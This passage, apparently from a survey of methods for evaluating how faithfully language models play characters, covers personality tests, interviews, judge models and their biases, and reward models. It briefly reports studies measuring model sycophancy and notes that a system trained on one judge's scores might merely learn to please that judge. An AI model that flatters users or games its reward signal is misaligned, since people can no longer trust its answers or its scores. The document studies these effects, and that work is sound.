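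A practical limit is that many characters lack Big Five labels. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, found labels for only 9 of the 77 characters in one role-playing benchmark and 25 of the 54 in another. They also counted characters with a distinctive four-letter type, defined as a score above 60 or below 40 per cent on all four dimensions. In the 54-character benchmark, 3 characters had a distinctive type according to self-report, 14 according to the interview and 33 according to the website.

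The website's scores and the tests' scores don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't necessarily show that both tests flatten the characters. A score of 90 per cent introverted on the website means that nine in ten voters chose "introverted", though all nine might consider the character only mildly so. The contrast between 3 and 14 is more informative because both figures come from questionnaires, and it fits *InCharacter*'s finding that self-report makes characters look alike.

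Reducing each trait to high or low loses much more information. Five traits with two values each allow only 32 types, so many characters must share a type. In Park and colleagues' data, Light Yagami and Mikoto Misaka have the same labels on every dimension of both scales. Light, from *Death Note*, is a student who kills people by writing their names in a notebook. Misaka is a schoolgirl who controls electricity and protects her friends. A model told to play Misaka could answer every question as Light would and still get full marks.

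The evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing exact scores instead of types, but that requires human ratings on the same numerical scale. Even exact scores would not show whether the character's voice and knowledge were right. A Dorcas who said, "Oh, I simply adore my little routines, darling!" would receive the same low openness score as one who said she had no complaint. A trait interview can reveal a wrong portrayal, such as a talkative and carefree Dorcas, but passing it is weak evidence that the portrayal is right.

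### From stated traits to behaviour

An interviewer asks the character about herself, but users usually talk to her about other things. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares the interview to asking an informant, such as a friend, what someone is like. But unlike a friend, the judge sees only the conversation that the evaluator set up.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-reported traits predict behaviour in 12 language models. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking with a card game. Another measured sycophancy by asking for a judgement on a moral dilemma, then repeating the question with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per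 cent of those ran in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers also told the models to be agreeable. This strongly raised their agreeableness scores on the questionnaire (estimated effect 3.95) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03). So questionnaire answers can change a lot without the change in behaviour that research on humans would predict. The models may still have been playing an agreeable person, since a kind person can hold firm on a moral question.

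Two other studies found similar gaps. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found systematic inconsistencies between what role-playing models said they believed and how they played the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how they usually behave in everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched their observed habits. These models were not playing characters, so the result is indirect evidence about role-play.

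None of the three studies used *InCharacter*'s interview, so they are mainly evidence against self-report. But Dorcas is still describing herself when she tells an interviewer that she likes routine. A more direct test is to look for the trait in a conversation about something else.

*PsyPlay* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of characters with assigned personality traits discuss everyday troubles such as work and relationships, then used GPT-3.5 to identify the traits from the dialogue. GPT-3.5 judged 80.31 per cent of the portrayals successful and agreed with human annotators on 499 of 567 trait judgements. The models portrayed positive personalities more successfully than negative ones. *FATE-5* (2026) gives the judge a simpler task. Two characters with different target personalities talk for ten turns, and the judge picks the one that shows more of a given trait. Human raters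 did the same for a sample of the dialogues.

Traits are more visible in some situations than in others. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used a personality classifier to compare models prompted to be high in a trait with models prompted to be low in it. The classifier told them apart most easily when the models were getting to know each other, and the differences shrank when they negotiated or worked on a survival problem. This may be faithful behaviour, since both sociable and shy people tend to get to the point when they have something urgent to settle.

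Quiet characters are especially hard to score. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) describes simulated customers who booked hotels and restaurants. In the hotel conversations, introverted customers used about 8 words per turn, while most others used between 13 and 37. In 100 restaurant conversations where the customer had no assigned personality, the judge labelled the customer emotionally stable in 74 and conscientious in 26. This suggests a judge might call Dorcas conscientious just because the model booked a table competently, even if it had ignored her profile.

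People's questionnaire scores normally differ somewhat from ratings based on conversation, too. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 volunteers fill in a standard Big Five questionnaire and have a guided conversation with a language model, which then estimated their traits. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, yet the volunteers rated both profiles as equally accurate. So a mismatch between a character's self-report and the judge's rating doesn't prove the role-playing is at fault.

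### Questions about the character's life

In another kind of interview, the interviewer drops the psychological scale and asks about the character's past, relationships and opinions. They could ask Dorcas how her husband died, why she and Amos don't speak, and what she thinks of the railways. Her answers would show her memory and voice as well as her personality.

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed models playing nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They asked 857 single questions and held 450 longer interviews, in which ChatGPT asked the questions and followed up when the character dodged one. The longer interviews can reveal when a model gradually drifts out of character. *InCharacter* can't detect this drift because it asks every question in a new conversation.

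GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities: memory of the character's life, values, personality, avoidance of knowledge the character should not have, and stability over time. It scored each quality separately, following written steps. For personality, the steps were to list the traits the answer showed, list the character's actual traits from the profile, compare the two, and give a score.

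Shao and colleagues trained a small model for each figure on invented scenes from that person's life. These models scored higher than two general-purpose models of the same size on every quality except values, and they did about as well as ChatGPT. The researchers suspected that their models' shorter answers had lowered the scores for values, in which case the judge's scores partly reflected length.

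When asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven described a father who beat him for mistakes at the keyboard and a mother who supported him in Vienna by working as a seamstress. Shao and colleagues thought the memories of his father made the answer more like a real person's than ChatGPT's, which read like an encyclopedia. But Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Without an answer key, a judge that doesn't check the answer against a biography may reward this vivid but false detail as a good memory.

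Invented characters avoid this difficulty because the profile is the only record of their lives. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 68 such characters, including a materialistic astronaut who paints, and 50 interview questions for each. A judge and human raters then scored ten models on the same five qualities as in *Character-LLM*. The judge and the humans ranked the models in almost the same order, and both put the researchers' own model, SimsChat, first, with 6.18 from the judge and 6.08 from the humans.

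The scores for individual qualities are less convincing than the overall ranking of the models. The human raters gave GPT-4o between 5.51 and 5.55 on all five qualities, and GPT-3.5 between 5.49 and 5.53. They probably scored every quality from one general impression of each model, though each model could be equally good at remembering a life, sharing a character's values and hiding modern knowledge.

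## Scoring replies with a language-model judge and no reference

Reference-free scoring works on ordinary conversation, because the judge needs only the character's profile and the dialogue. Questionnaires and interviews restrict what the character can talk about. Most role-play studies that use judges give them no reference, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *PersonaEval*.

### Scoring one reply or comparing two

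A judge can grade each reply separately, or it can read two replies and pick the better one. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, call these pointwise scoring and pairwise preference. A pointwise prompt for Dorcas might read:

> Read the profile, the conversation and the character's last reply. Judge only whether this character would say and do these things. Ignore length, polish and entertainment value. Give separate scores from 1 to 5 for manner of speech, decisions and limits of knowledge. A 1 means the reply contradicts the profile, a 3 means almost anyone could have said it, and a 5 means it fits this character in particular. Quote the words that justify each score. If the reply gives no evidence on a point, write "not tested".

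The reply with the penicillin joke should get 1 for speech, 1 for the decision and 1 for limits of knowledge. The reply "Lock's shut till first light. Carry her to the doctor" should get 5 for speech and 5 for the decision, with limits of knowledge marked "not tested".

With some rubrics, the judge builds the score from separate observations. In *EvolvingWorld*, which tests characters over many scenes of a story, the judge starts at 50, adds 1 to 10 points for each merit it finds and subtracts 1 to 10 for each fault. The result can't go below 0 or above 100. The judge scores each quality, such as speaking style or fidelity to the profile, in a separate call with its own rubric.

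For a pairwise test, the evaluator shows the judge two replies to the same message and asks which fits the profile better, with a tie allowed. The judge then doesn't need to apply a rating scale consistently. But the result is only relative, so one model may win even if both break character by having Dorcas open the lock. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models need ten pointwise judgements per scene, but 45 if the judge compares every pair.

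Pairwise judges can also favour a reply because of its position. Evaluators usually guard against this by running each pair twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if both runs agree. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 scenes. It prefers X in both orders on 45 scenes, prefers Y in both orders on 30, and picks whichever reply comes first on the other 25. An evaluator who always put X first would report 70 wins for X. With the swap, X has 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties.

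A judge that chose at random would contradict itself, and so produce a tie, on about half the scenes. If the tie rate is near 50 per cent, we can therefore learn very little from the comparison. Judging each pair in both orders only guards against bias from the order of the replies. A judge biased towards long replies will still pick the longer one in either position.

### Other influences on the score

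*TRACE BENCH* lists a judge's preferences for length, for a certain style and for its own output among the common risks of this method, but doesn't measure them. An evaluator can check the scores for each of these preferences.

**Length.** Longer replies may get higher marks because they are better, so a cleaner test for length bias is to add a harmless sentence to a reply and score it again. Shao and colleagues suspected that their models got lower marks for values because their answers were short. A rubric that adds up merits could also favour longer replies, even if the judge is unbiased. Dorcas's two short sentences about the lock might earn 8 points for keeping the rule and 7 for dry speech, bringing the score to 65. A similar but longer reply could score 80 because it contains more to praise. It also gives the model more chances to make mistakes, but a competent model may make few.

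Language models trained as assistants tend to write balanced, tidy answers, and a judge trained the same way may favor them. *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in role-playing models, uses a rubric written to counter this. Its judge deducts marks for numbered lists, bold type, stock conclusions, and advice that weighs both sides without taking one. Penalizing balanced advice suits an outspoken character but could be unfair to a diplomat whose profile says she never commits herself. Stripping the formatting from a reply and scoring it again would show how much the layout affected the score.

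A judge may favour models from its own company. In the main results of *EvolvingWorld*, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 came first for playing characters, with an average of 94.97, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself came second with 89.23. The best model from another company, GPT-5.3-Chat, scored 85.36. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but the Claude models may also have been the best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did well in *TRACE BENCH*, where a Qwen model did the scoring, ranking third of 26 for character consistency. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can have judges from several companies score the same replies and check whether each company's models score higher under their own judge.

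In *TRACE BENCH*, M2-HER and Ministral-3-14B both satisfied 87.82 per cent of the requirements drawn from the profiles. For language quality, which a judge scored separately, M2-HER got 97.26 and Ministral only 66.46. A judge asked for one overall mark would probably rate M2-HER as much better at role-play because of its fluency, although the two models were equally faithful as measured by the profile requirements.

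Scoring each quality in its own call makes this less likely. In *EvolvingWorld*, Kimi-K2.5 scored 87.52 for acting on its characters' motives but 61.45 for speaking style, a difference that a single score would hide. However, the study's fidelity scores also depend on formatting. If a model's badly formatted output ends a simulation early, a formula lowers its scores for the affected task as though one more scene had scored zero. A model that averaged 80 over four scenes before such a failure would drop to 64, although its acting in those scenes was no worse.

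**Traits that never came up.** *TRACE BENCH* examined 95 published conversations from a benchmark by the company MiniMax. They were 102 messages long, yet together they covered only 73.74 per cent of the points in the characters' profiles. One conversation had an average judge score of 99.5, although it tested only five of nine points. It drifted to an old photograph and never reached the character's Mafia secrets.

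The judge's scores may partly reflect such gaps. In the five conversations that *TRACE BENCH* describes in detail, the scores fall as the share of points tested falls. But the lowest-scoring conversation still got 75.4 after testing only 5 of 20 points. The "not tested" option in the sample prompt prevents invented scores but leaves some points unscored. To score those points, the evaluator has to steer the conversation towards them, as checklist tests do.

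### When the judge doesn't know the character

A judge's training data may cover a famous character well, but for an obscure one the judge has only the profile. More generally, according to You et al., when the facts are missing from both the prompt and the judge's own knowledge, the judge relies on its prior expectations and may penalise valid answers that are new to it.

Suppose a little-known novel has a lock-keeper much like Dorcas, and a user asks how her husband died. One model replies that he drowned saving a child. Another replies that he fell in drunk, which is what happens in the novel, but the profile mentions only the drowning. A judge with no information about the novel beyond the profile has no basis for scoring the true reply higher, and may well score the false one higher because it is more moving and suits a dutiful widow.

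Surprising behaviour creates the same difficulty. If the lock-keeper breaks her rule once in the novel, for a man she dislikes, a model that reproduces this will seem to have made a mistake. The judge is in effect scoring whether a person of this type would probably say such a thing. That is all it can score for Dorcas beyond the five lines of her profile, but for a character from a book, what is plausible can differ from what the book shows.

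Some newer judges can search for evidence before scoring a reply, so they could look up a published character. You et al. compared five such judges on general benchmarks and found uneven gains. Searching also can't help with a character who exists only in a user's prompt.

### Whether judges can recognise a character

*PersonaEval* tests judges on a task that has a right answer. The argument is that a judge can't assess how well a model plays Ron Weasley unless it can tell Ron's words from other people's. Each item has two turns of dialogue. The judge is told who speaks first and must work out who replies. It gets profiles of four candidates, in random order, and divides 100 per cent of its confidence among them. The candidate with the largest share is its answer.

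The 28,565 items come from three sources:

- 26,208 are from the English novels in the *CoSER* dataset.
- 1,658 are from Chinese screenplays.
- 699 are from a series of videos by the magazine *Wired*, in which experts explain a subject to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and another expert. These items have five options, one for each level.

For the novels and screenplays, three text-similarity programs each picked the profile closest to the right one, and these profiles became the wrong options. The researchers also removed very short replies, such as "Exactly", because nobody could identify a speaker from them.

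| Judge | Right speaker ranked first | Right speaker in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-max | 36.1% | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4% | 71.6% |

In four of the five examples that Zhou and colleagues print, one of the four options is the person who has just spoken. A judge that rules this person out and guesses among the other three would be right 33 per cent of the time, rather than 25. If those examples are typical, GPT-3.5 did no better than that. GPT-3.5 was also the judge in *Character-LLM*, so this result is a reason to be cautious about the scores it gave Beethoven and Cleopatra.

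Twenty students answered 50 of the items and averaged 90.8 per cent. The lowest individual score was 82 per cent and the highest 98.

The mistakes are as informative as the scores. In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, then says he wants to know what Draco Malfoy is up to. Ron replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75 per cent chance of being the speaker and Ron 10 per cent. It judged the tone too measured for Ron, who usually reacts more strongly.

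A judge that reasons this way would mark down a line that J. K. Rowling wrote for Ron because it doesn't sound enough like a summary of him. A model that made Ron hot-headed in every reply might score higher than Ron as Rowling wrote him. Characters in novels behave in more varied ways than their profiles describe, and a judge that has only the profile can mistake that variety for error.

In another item, a character recalls something "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the speaker as Ron with 85 per cent confidence, partly on the grounds that Ron would naturally quote his father. But the speaker was Harry, and Ron calls his father Dad. The same judge might therefore miss the error if a model playing Ron called his father Mr. Weasley.

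### How much PersonaEval proves

The main objection is that the 68.8 per cent is a score on difficult cases. The researchers kept an item only if Qwen-max gave the right answer 50 per cent confidence or less. Together with the removal of short replies, this cut a pool of over 110,000 items to about a quarter of its size. If Gemini had answered every discarded item correctly, its accuracy on the whole pool would have been about 92 per cent. That is a best case, since some discarded replies were too short to identify.

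Zhou and colleagues accept that the items are hardest for the Qwen family and for models of similar ability. They say they wanted to expose a weakness in reasoning, and that the unfiltered pool was full of trivial cases, such as replies that name the speaker. Filtering is reasonable for testing whether judges make mistakes that people don't, but the results don't show how often a judge will go wrong on ordinary dialogue.

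The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the 90.8 and 68.8 per cent come from different sets of questions. The students answered 50 items that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues consider this a cautious choice and expect that people would have done even better on a random sample. People might also have done worse, because a model is likely to be unsure when a snippet contains few clues, so selecting confident errors may have removed the items that people would find hardest too. The result does show that people can solve many items on which a strong judge is confidently wrong.

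Two turns of dialogue are also far less than a judge normally sees, and Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a first step towards longer conversations. More context would probably help. In practice, the judge is also told which character the model is playing, so it doesn't have to guess the speaker. But it still has to be able to tell the characters apart to notice when a model playing Ron talks like Hermione.

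Some items are flawed. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. In another, from *A Storm of Swords*, the researchers' analysis explains why the speaker must be Tyrion Lannister, but the answer key names his father, Tywin. The characters' thoughts, which appear in the snippets alongside their speech, are another problem. Zhou and colleagues describe the material as written by people, yet a language model inferred some of the thoughts in *CoSER*. Gemini chose Hermione partly because of a cautious thought before the reply. If a model invented that thought, the judge was marked wrong for trusting a false clue.

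The scores also belong to models from 2025 or earlier, and scores were rising. DeepSeek-V3 went from 38.2 per cent in its December 2024 version to 43.4 per cent in its March 2025 version. QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason at length, scored 54.0 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The best judges of late 2026 reason much better than any of these and would probably score higher.

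Training a model to play characters did not make it a better judge. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro identified 47.6 per cent of the speakers in the Chinese screenplays, but the version with extra role-play training identified 34.1 per cent. The smaller *CoSER* model couldn't follow the instructions well enough to take the test. Worked examples in the prompt did help. Five examples raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the novels from 43.3 to 54.1 per cent.

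### Agreement with people and between judges

Evaluators usually defend a judge by showing that its scores agree with those of human raters or other judges. Zhang and colleagues report some of the highest figures. Over 200 questions, GPT-5.1's scores had Pearson correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, nearly as high as the 0.88 between the annotators. But GPT-5.1 also read a reference reply for each question, so the result is good evidence for judging with a reference but doesn't show that the model would have done as well without one.

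*Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between scoring with and without a reference. In the study, models played suspects and then explained the crime. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 samples of each task, rating the role-play for coherence and naturalness without a reference and scoring the explanations against reference answers.

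| | Role-play, no reference | Explanation of the crime, with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa between judges | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Pearson correlation between pairs of judges | 0.64 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation of the judges' average with humans | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Every measure is lower for role-play. The missing reference is a likely reason, but the tasks also differ in other ways. An explanation of a murder contains facts that are right or wrong, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a conversation sounds natural. Zhong and colleagues also used a judge's scores to train their own model, and the scores for role-play fluctuated more during training than those for questions with standard answers.

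A kappa of 0.47 may understate the agreement between judges because kappa, in its plain form, treats a 7 and an 8 on the ten-point role-play scale as a complete disagreement. The correlations give partial credit for near misses, but they are also modest. At 0.64 to 0.72, they mean that one judge's scores account for only about 41 to 52 per cent of the variation in another's.

Individual scores could also be far from the human ones. In 14 per cent of the role-play samples, the judges' average differed from the human score by three points or more. With DeepSeek-R1 as the only judge, the share was 18 per cent. The best and worst of the three commercial models in the study, Claude and GPT-4V, were only 1.46 points apart in role-play. A single score is therefore weak evidence of a reply's quality, although errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average over many replies.

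Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Three judges that haven't read the novel about the lock-keeper could all prefer the husband who died saving a child, because they learned the same expectations from much the same text. Their agreement shows that another judge would give a similar score. To show that the score is correct, the evaluator has to compare it with something outside the judges, such as the novel or the opinion of people who know the character.

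*PersonaEval* provides some evidence of this difference because its items have right answers. The researchers asked the same judge each question three or five times and took the majority answer, which hardly improved accuracy. Repetition removes random slips, but if the judge misreads Ron for the same reason each time, the majority answer will still be wrong.

The level of agreement also depends on how a study calculates it. Zhang and colleagues report over 99 per cent agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this figure is based on each system's average scores across all 200 questions. Suppose one judge gives four replies 5, 3, 5 and 3, and another gives them 3, 5, 3 and 5. Both averages are 4, so agreement by this measure is 100 per cent, although the judges disagree about every reply.

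The formula also overstates agreement when systems' scores are close together. Applying it to GPT-5.1's scores for the weakest system in that comparison and Gemini's scores for the strongest still gives 88 per cent "agreement". The useful range is therefore roughly 88 to 100 per cent, which makes 99 per cent less impressive than it looks.

The second judge, Gemini, was still useful because Zhang and colleagues had used GPT-5.1's scores both as the training reward for their system and to evaluate it. The system might simply have learned to produce replies that GPT-5.1 scores highly. Under Gemini, it kept almost exactly the same lead over the other systems, so a quirk of GPT-5.1 is an unlikely explanation for the lead, though the two judges could share a bias.

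An evaluator without a novel or a real person to consult can at least test the judge on known errors. For Dorcas, the evaluator could take 20 replies that careful readers of her profile accept and make a copy of each with one fault, such as an endearment, an open lock, or a mention of penicillin. A sound judge should score nearly every faulty copy below its original. The evaluator should also add subtler faults, such as a dry refusal that is slightly too apologetic. If the judge catches only the obvious faults, its scores can identify a badly played Dorcas but can't reliably rank two good ones.

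## Training a reward model on ratings

A prompted judge applies the standards it learned in its general training. An evaluator who wants to apply people's standards instead can collect human ratings of many replies and train a smaller model to predict them. Like the prompted judge, this reward model needs only the profile and the conversation to score a new reply.

### From ratings to scores

The evaluator first collects replies of varying quality, usually from several role-playing models. If all the replies are good, the reward model has no bad examples to learn from. In *Crab*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write poor dialogue and mixed it into their data.

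People then rate the replies, and getting them to agree can take several attempts. He et al. started with a scale from 1 to 10, then cut it to five levels and finally to four, from 0 to 3, because their annotators disagreed too much. They also dropped the empathy score because its ratings varied widely and much of the dialogue gave no evidence of empathy. In the final version, two people rated each dialogue and a third settled disagreements.

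The reward model learns to predict the ratings people gave. Suppose raters give the reply "Lock's shut till first light. Carry her to the doctor" a 5 out of 5 and the model predicts 3.5. The training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error of 1.5, and does the same for thousands of other replies. Some reward models write the rating as text, and training makes the right digit more probable.

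If people compared replies instead, there is no rating to predict. The model gives each reply a score, *r*, and a formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that 50 per cent of raters will prefer each one. If one reply scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73 per cent will prefer it, and a 2-point difference raises this to 88 per cent. Suppose the model initially gives Dorcas's dry refusal 0.5 and the reply with the penicillin joke 1.5. It then predicts that 27 per cent of raters will prefer the refusal. If the raters did prefer it, training raises the refusal's score and lowers the score of the reply with the joke.

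This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply in a conversation would change none of the predictions. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, and the results are only relative, as with a pairwise judge. But the finished reward model scores each reply separately, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of models.

Finally, the evaluator checks the reward model on replies that weren't in its training data. Some of these should come from new characters, because the model may have learned facts about particular characters instead of general signs of fidelity.

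### Five scorers with three names

Some reward models in this literature share a name. He and colleagues call theirs RoleRM, as do Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. Two unrelated models are called CharacterRM, one from CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, and the other from *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a simulated world for testing role-play.

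| Scorer | Source | Main training data | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterRM | CharacterEval | Human ratings from a benchmark with 77 characters and 1,785 dialogues | Chose the better reply in 61% of pairs in RoleRMBench |
| CharacterJudge | Zhou and colleagues, *CharacterBench* | 19,609 of 22,859 human-rated replies | Pearson 0.68 in Chinese, 0.64 in English |
| RoleRM | He and colleagues, *Crab* | Human ratings from 0 to 3 on six qualities | Closer to human marks than ChatGPT |
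| RoleRM | Ding and colleagues, *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* | About 205,000 pairs from human rankings, plus other data | Chose the better reply in 88% of pairs |
| CharacterRM | Wang and colleagues, *CharacterBox* | GPT-4's scores for 100 scenes | Pearson 0.61 |

The percentages and correlations in the last column measure different things on different tests, so they don't give a ranking of all five.

CharacterJudge has the most detailed published results. It outperformed the best prompted judge in the same test, GLM-4, whose correlations averaged 0.48 in Chinese and 0.47 in English. Its lead was especially large on subjective qualities. For how human-like a reply seems, CharacterJudge reached a correlation of 0.52 in Chinese, while no prompted judge got above 0.21.

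Much of this accuracy depends on showing CharacterJudge, for most qualities, the fragment of the profile or conversation that the question is about, such as the line that places a character in seventeenth-century England. Without these fragments, its average correlation fell to 0.51 in Chinese and 0.48 in English. GLM-4 without the fragments reached 0.41 and 0.44, so CharacterJudge still did better, but only slightly in English. Ordinary conversations don't come with these fragments picked out, so CharacterJudge's correlations on them will probably be closer to 0.51 and 0.48.

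The evidence for Crab's RoleRM is less clear. Crab says in its summary that RoleRM "significantly outperforms" ChatGPT and other evaluators, but in its results it says "insignificantly". Crab does show that ChatGPT tends to mark too generously. ChatGPT gave "I have not yet made up my mind" full marks for role language, role knowledge, emotional expression and engagement, although the sentence shows almost nothing about any of them.

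To train CharacterBox's reward model, CharacterRM, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's scores instead of human ratings. They had GPT-4 score nine models acting out scenes, then trained the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B to reproduce those scores, a method called distillation. Training raised the small model's correlation with three human experts' scores from 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4. But the small model also learns GPT-4's preferences, so if GPT-4 gives higher marks to a lock-keeper whose husband died saving a child, the small model will too.

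### Continuous implicit preferences

Ding and colleagues argue that people can't score subjective qualities consistently, and that a choice between two replies doesn't show whether one is slightly better or much better. In their solution, annotators read a profile and a conversation, then rank five possible replies from best to worst. They call this "continuous implicit preferences", "continuous" because they assume quality lies on a smooth scale and "implicit" because annotators never write down a reply's position on it.

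A program splits each ranking into pairs. With five replies, it can do this in three ways:

- Pairing only neighbours in the ranking gives four pairs.
- Taking every pair that includes the best or the worst reply gives seven.
- Taking every possible pair gives ten.

Training then uses the ordinary pairwise formula, so each pair records only which reply won. Combining the pairs produces the finer scale. If Dorcas's dry refusal beats a wordier refusal, and both beat the penicillin joke, the model has to score the wordier refusal between the other two.

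Training on neighbouring pairs alone did not produce a stable model. The other two methods worked better, and both improved when Ding and colleagues removed uncertain rankings. Even experienced annotators found it hard to order all five replies, so several experts rechecked only the best and worst replies in the doubtful cases.

RoleRMBench tests whether a model gives the higher score to whichever of two replies people preferred. It covers seven capabilities: storytelling, scene changes, role consistency, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns and attractiveness. The reward model RoleRM was right on 88.32 per cent of pairs, compared with 70.58 per cent for the best existing open reward model and 69.12 per cent for GPT-4o. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Ding and colleagues report a relative gain of more than 24 per cent over the best open model, which is a difference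 of 17.7 percentage points.

RoleRM's lowest score was 80.28 per cent, on role consistency, the capability closest to fidelity. The published percentages for this capability are consistent with a test of only 71 pairs. If so, RoleRM got 57 right and the best of the other scorers got 50, an encouraging but small lead.

RoleRM may also have had an advantage on RoleRMBench, because its training data came partly from the same datasets as the benchmark, though from different parts of them. The better replies in the benchmark started as human-written lines from novels and scripts, which DeepSeek reworded to look more like a model's writing. A scorer trained on similar material could learn to pick out such lines. The rewording cut the disagreement rate among human annotators from 14.2 to 2.8 per cent, but it probably also removed some of each character's voice. RoleRMBench is therefore a better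 test of whether a scorer can recognise what a character would say than of whether it can recognise how they would say it.

### Isolated scores and comparisons

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CPO* that a scorer that reads one reply at a time has no clear standard for what a score of 0.8 means. Two quite different replies may get the same score, and the same reply may get 0.7 on one run and 0.9 on another. Their method, Comparative Policy Optimization, therefore trains role-playing models by comparing replies with each other.

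Training can magnify this noise. GRPO generates a group of replies to the same message and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally good replies score 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. GRPO converts these scores to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same results, so small random differences in scoring affect the model as much as large real differences in quality.

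CPO instead shows the scorer the whole group of replies at once. Ye and colleagues tested this on 50 conversations with five replies to each. Group scoring improved the correlation with human marks by 15 to 25 per cent, depending on the scoring model. The scorers were prompted general-purpose models, so the result is only indirect evidence about trained reward models.

Comparing replies reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In a separate test, five annotators and three judges compared pairs of whole conversations. Even when all five annotators agreed, the best judge, DeepSeek-R1, chose the same winner only 73.9 per cent of the time. All three judges did worse as the annotators disagreed more.

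Ye and colleagues also had three graduate students compare pairs of 15-turn conversations in 50 scenarios. The students preferred the CPO version of Qwen2.5-7B to the GRPO version more often than the reverse, but by a smaller margin than in the automatic comparison. They often disagreed about individual pairs (kappa was 0.473), and the researchers left out any case in which all three gave different verdicts. On CharacterEval and CharacterBench, the CPO version scored only 0.06 and 0.08 points higher than the GRPO version, on five-point scales.

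### The cost of labels and scores

Most of the cost of a reward model comes before it is used, because people have to rate the examples it is trained on. Zhou and colleagues had at least two people rate each of the 22,859 replies in CharacterBench, which makes over 45,000 ratings, not counting annotator training and spot checks. Ye and colleagues paid their annotators 18 yuan per sample. At that rate, CharacterBench's ratings would cost about 820,000 yuan, although single replies should cost less to rate than the long conversations Ye's annotators read.

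Scoring costs little once the model is trained. All the scorers in the table except CharacterEval's CharacterRM use base models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a single graphics card without fees to an outside company. A downloaded scorer also stays the same, while a company may change or withdraw a commercial judge. CharacterJudge saves less because it scores each reply ten times and takes the most common answer. With a single score, its average correlation drops by 0.04 in both languages.

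For testing one version of Dorcas on 50 replies, having people rate them is better than training a reward model. A reward model makes more sense for a large benchmark or for training, which needs far more scores. CPO, for example, generates 16 replies to every message and scores them all.

### New characters, languages and models

A scorer may fail on characters unlike those in its training data. Zhou and colleagues had ten annotators talk to ten models in Chinese and give each an overall mark, then compared the resulting ranking with those from existing benchmarks. The ranking from CharacterEval, whose 77 characters are all fictional, had a Spearman correlation of only 0.21 with the human ranking. For celebrities, everyday people and non-human characters, the correlation was −0.34, so models that people marked lower tended to rank higher on CharacterEval.

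CharacterBench, which covers 3,956 characters of many kinds, reached 0.73 overall and 0.53 on the characters outside fiction. These figures are rough because they depend on only ten models. But CharacterJudge was about as accurate on replies from 642 characters it had never seen as on those from familiar ones. Varied training data seems to solve much of the problem.

There is less evidence about new languages. The replies in CharacterBench were originally in Chinese, and Zhou and colleagues translated them with GPT-4o and trained a separate English scorer on the translations. They also tested the scorer on translations, so its correlation of 0.64 doesn't show how well it handles dialogue originally written in English. Dorcas's voice depends on clipped phrases such as "Lock's shut", which may be rare in translations from Chinese.

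The published accuracy also doesn't cover newer models, whose mistakes may be subtler. Every reply in CharacterBench, including those in the test set, came from one of seven models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and all seven were among the ten in the ranking test. Researchers still use these scorers on new systems. For example, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the reward models from both CharacterEval and CharacterBench.

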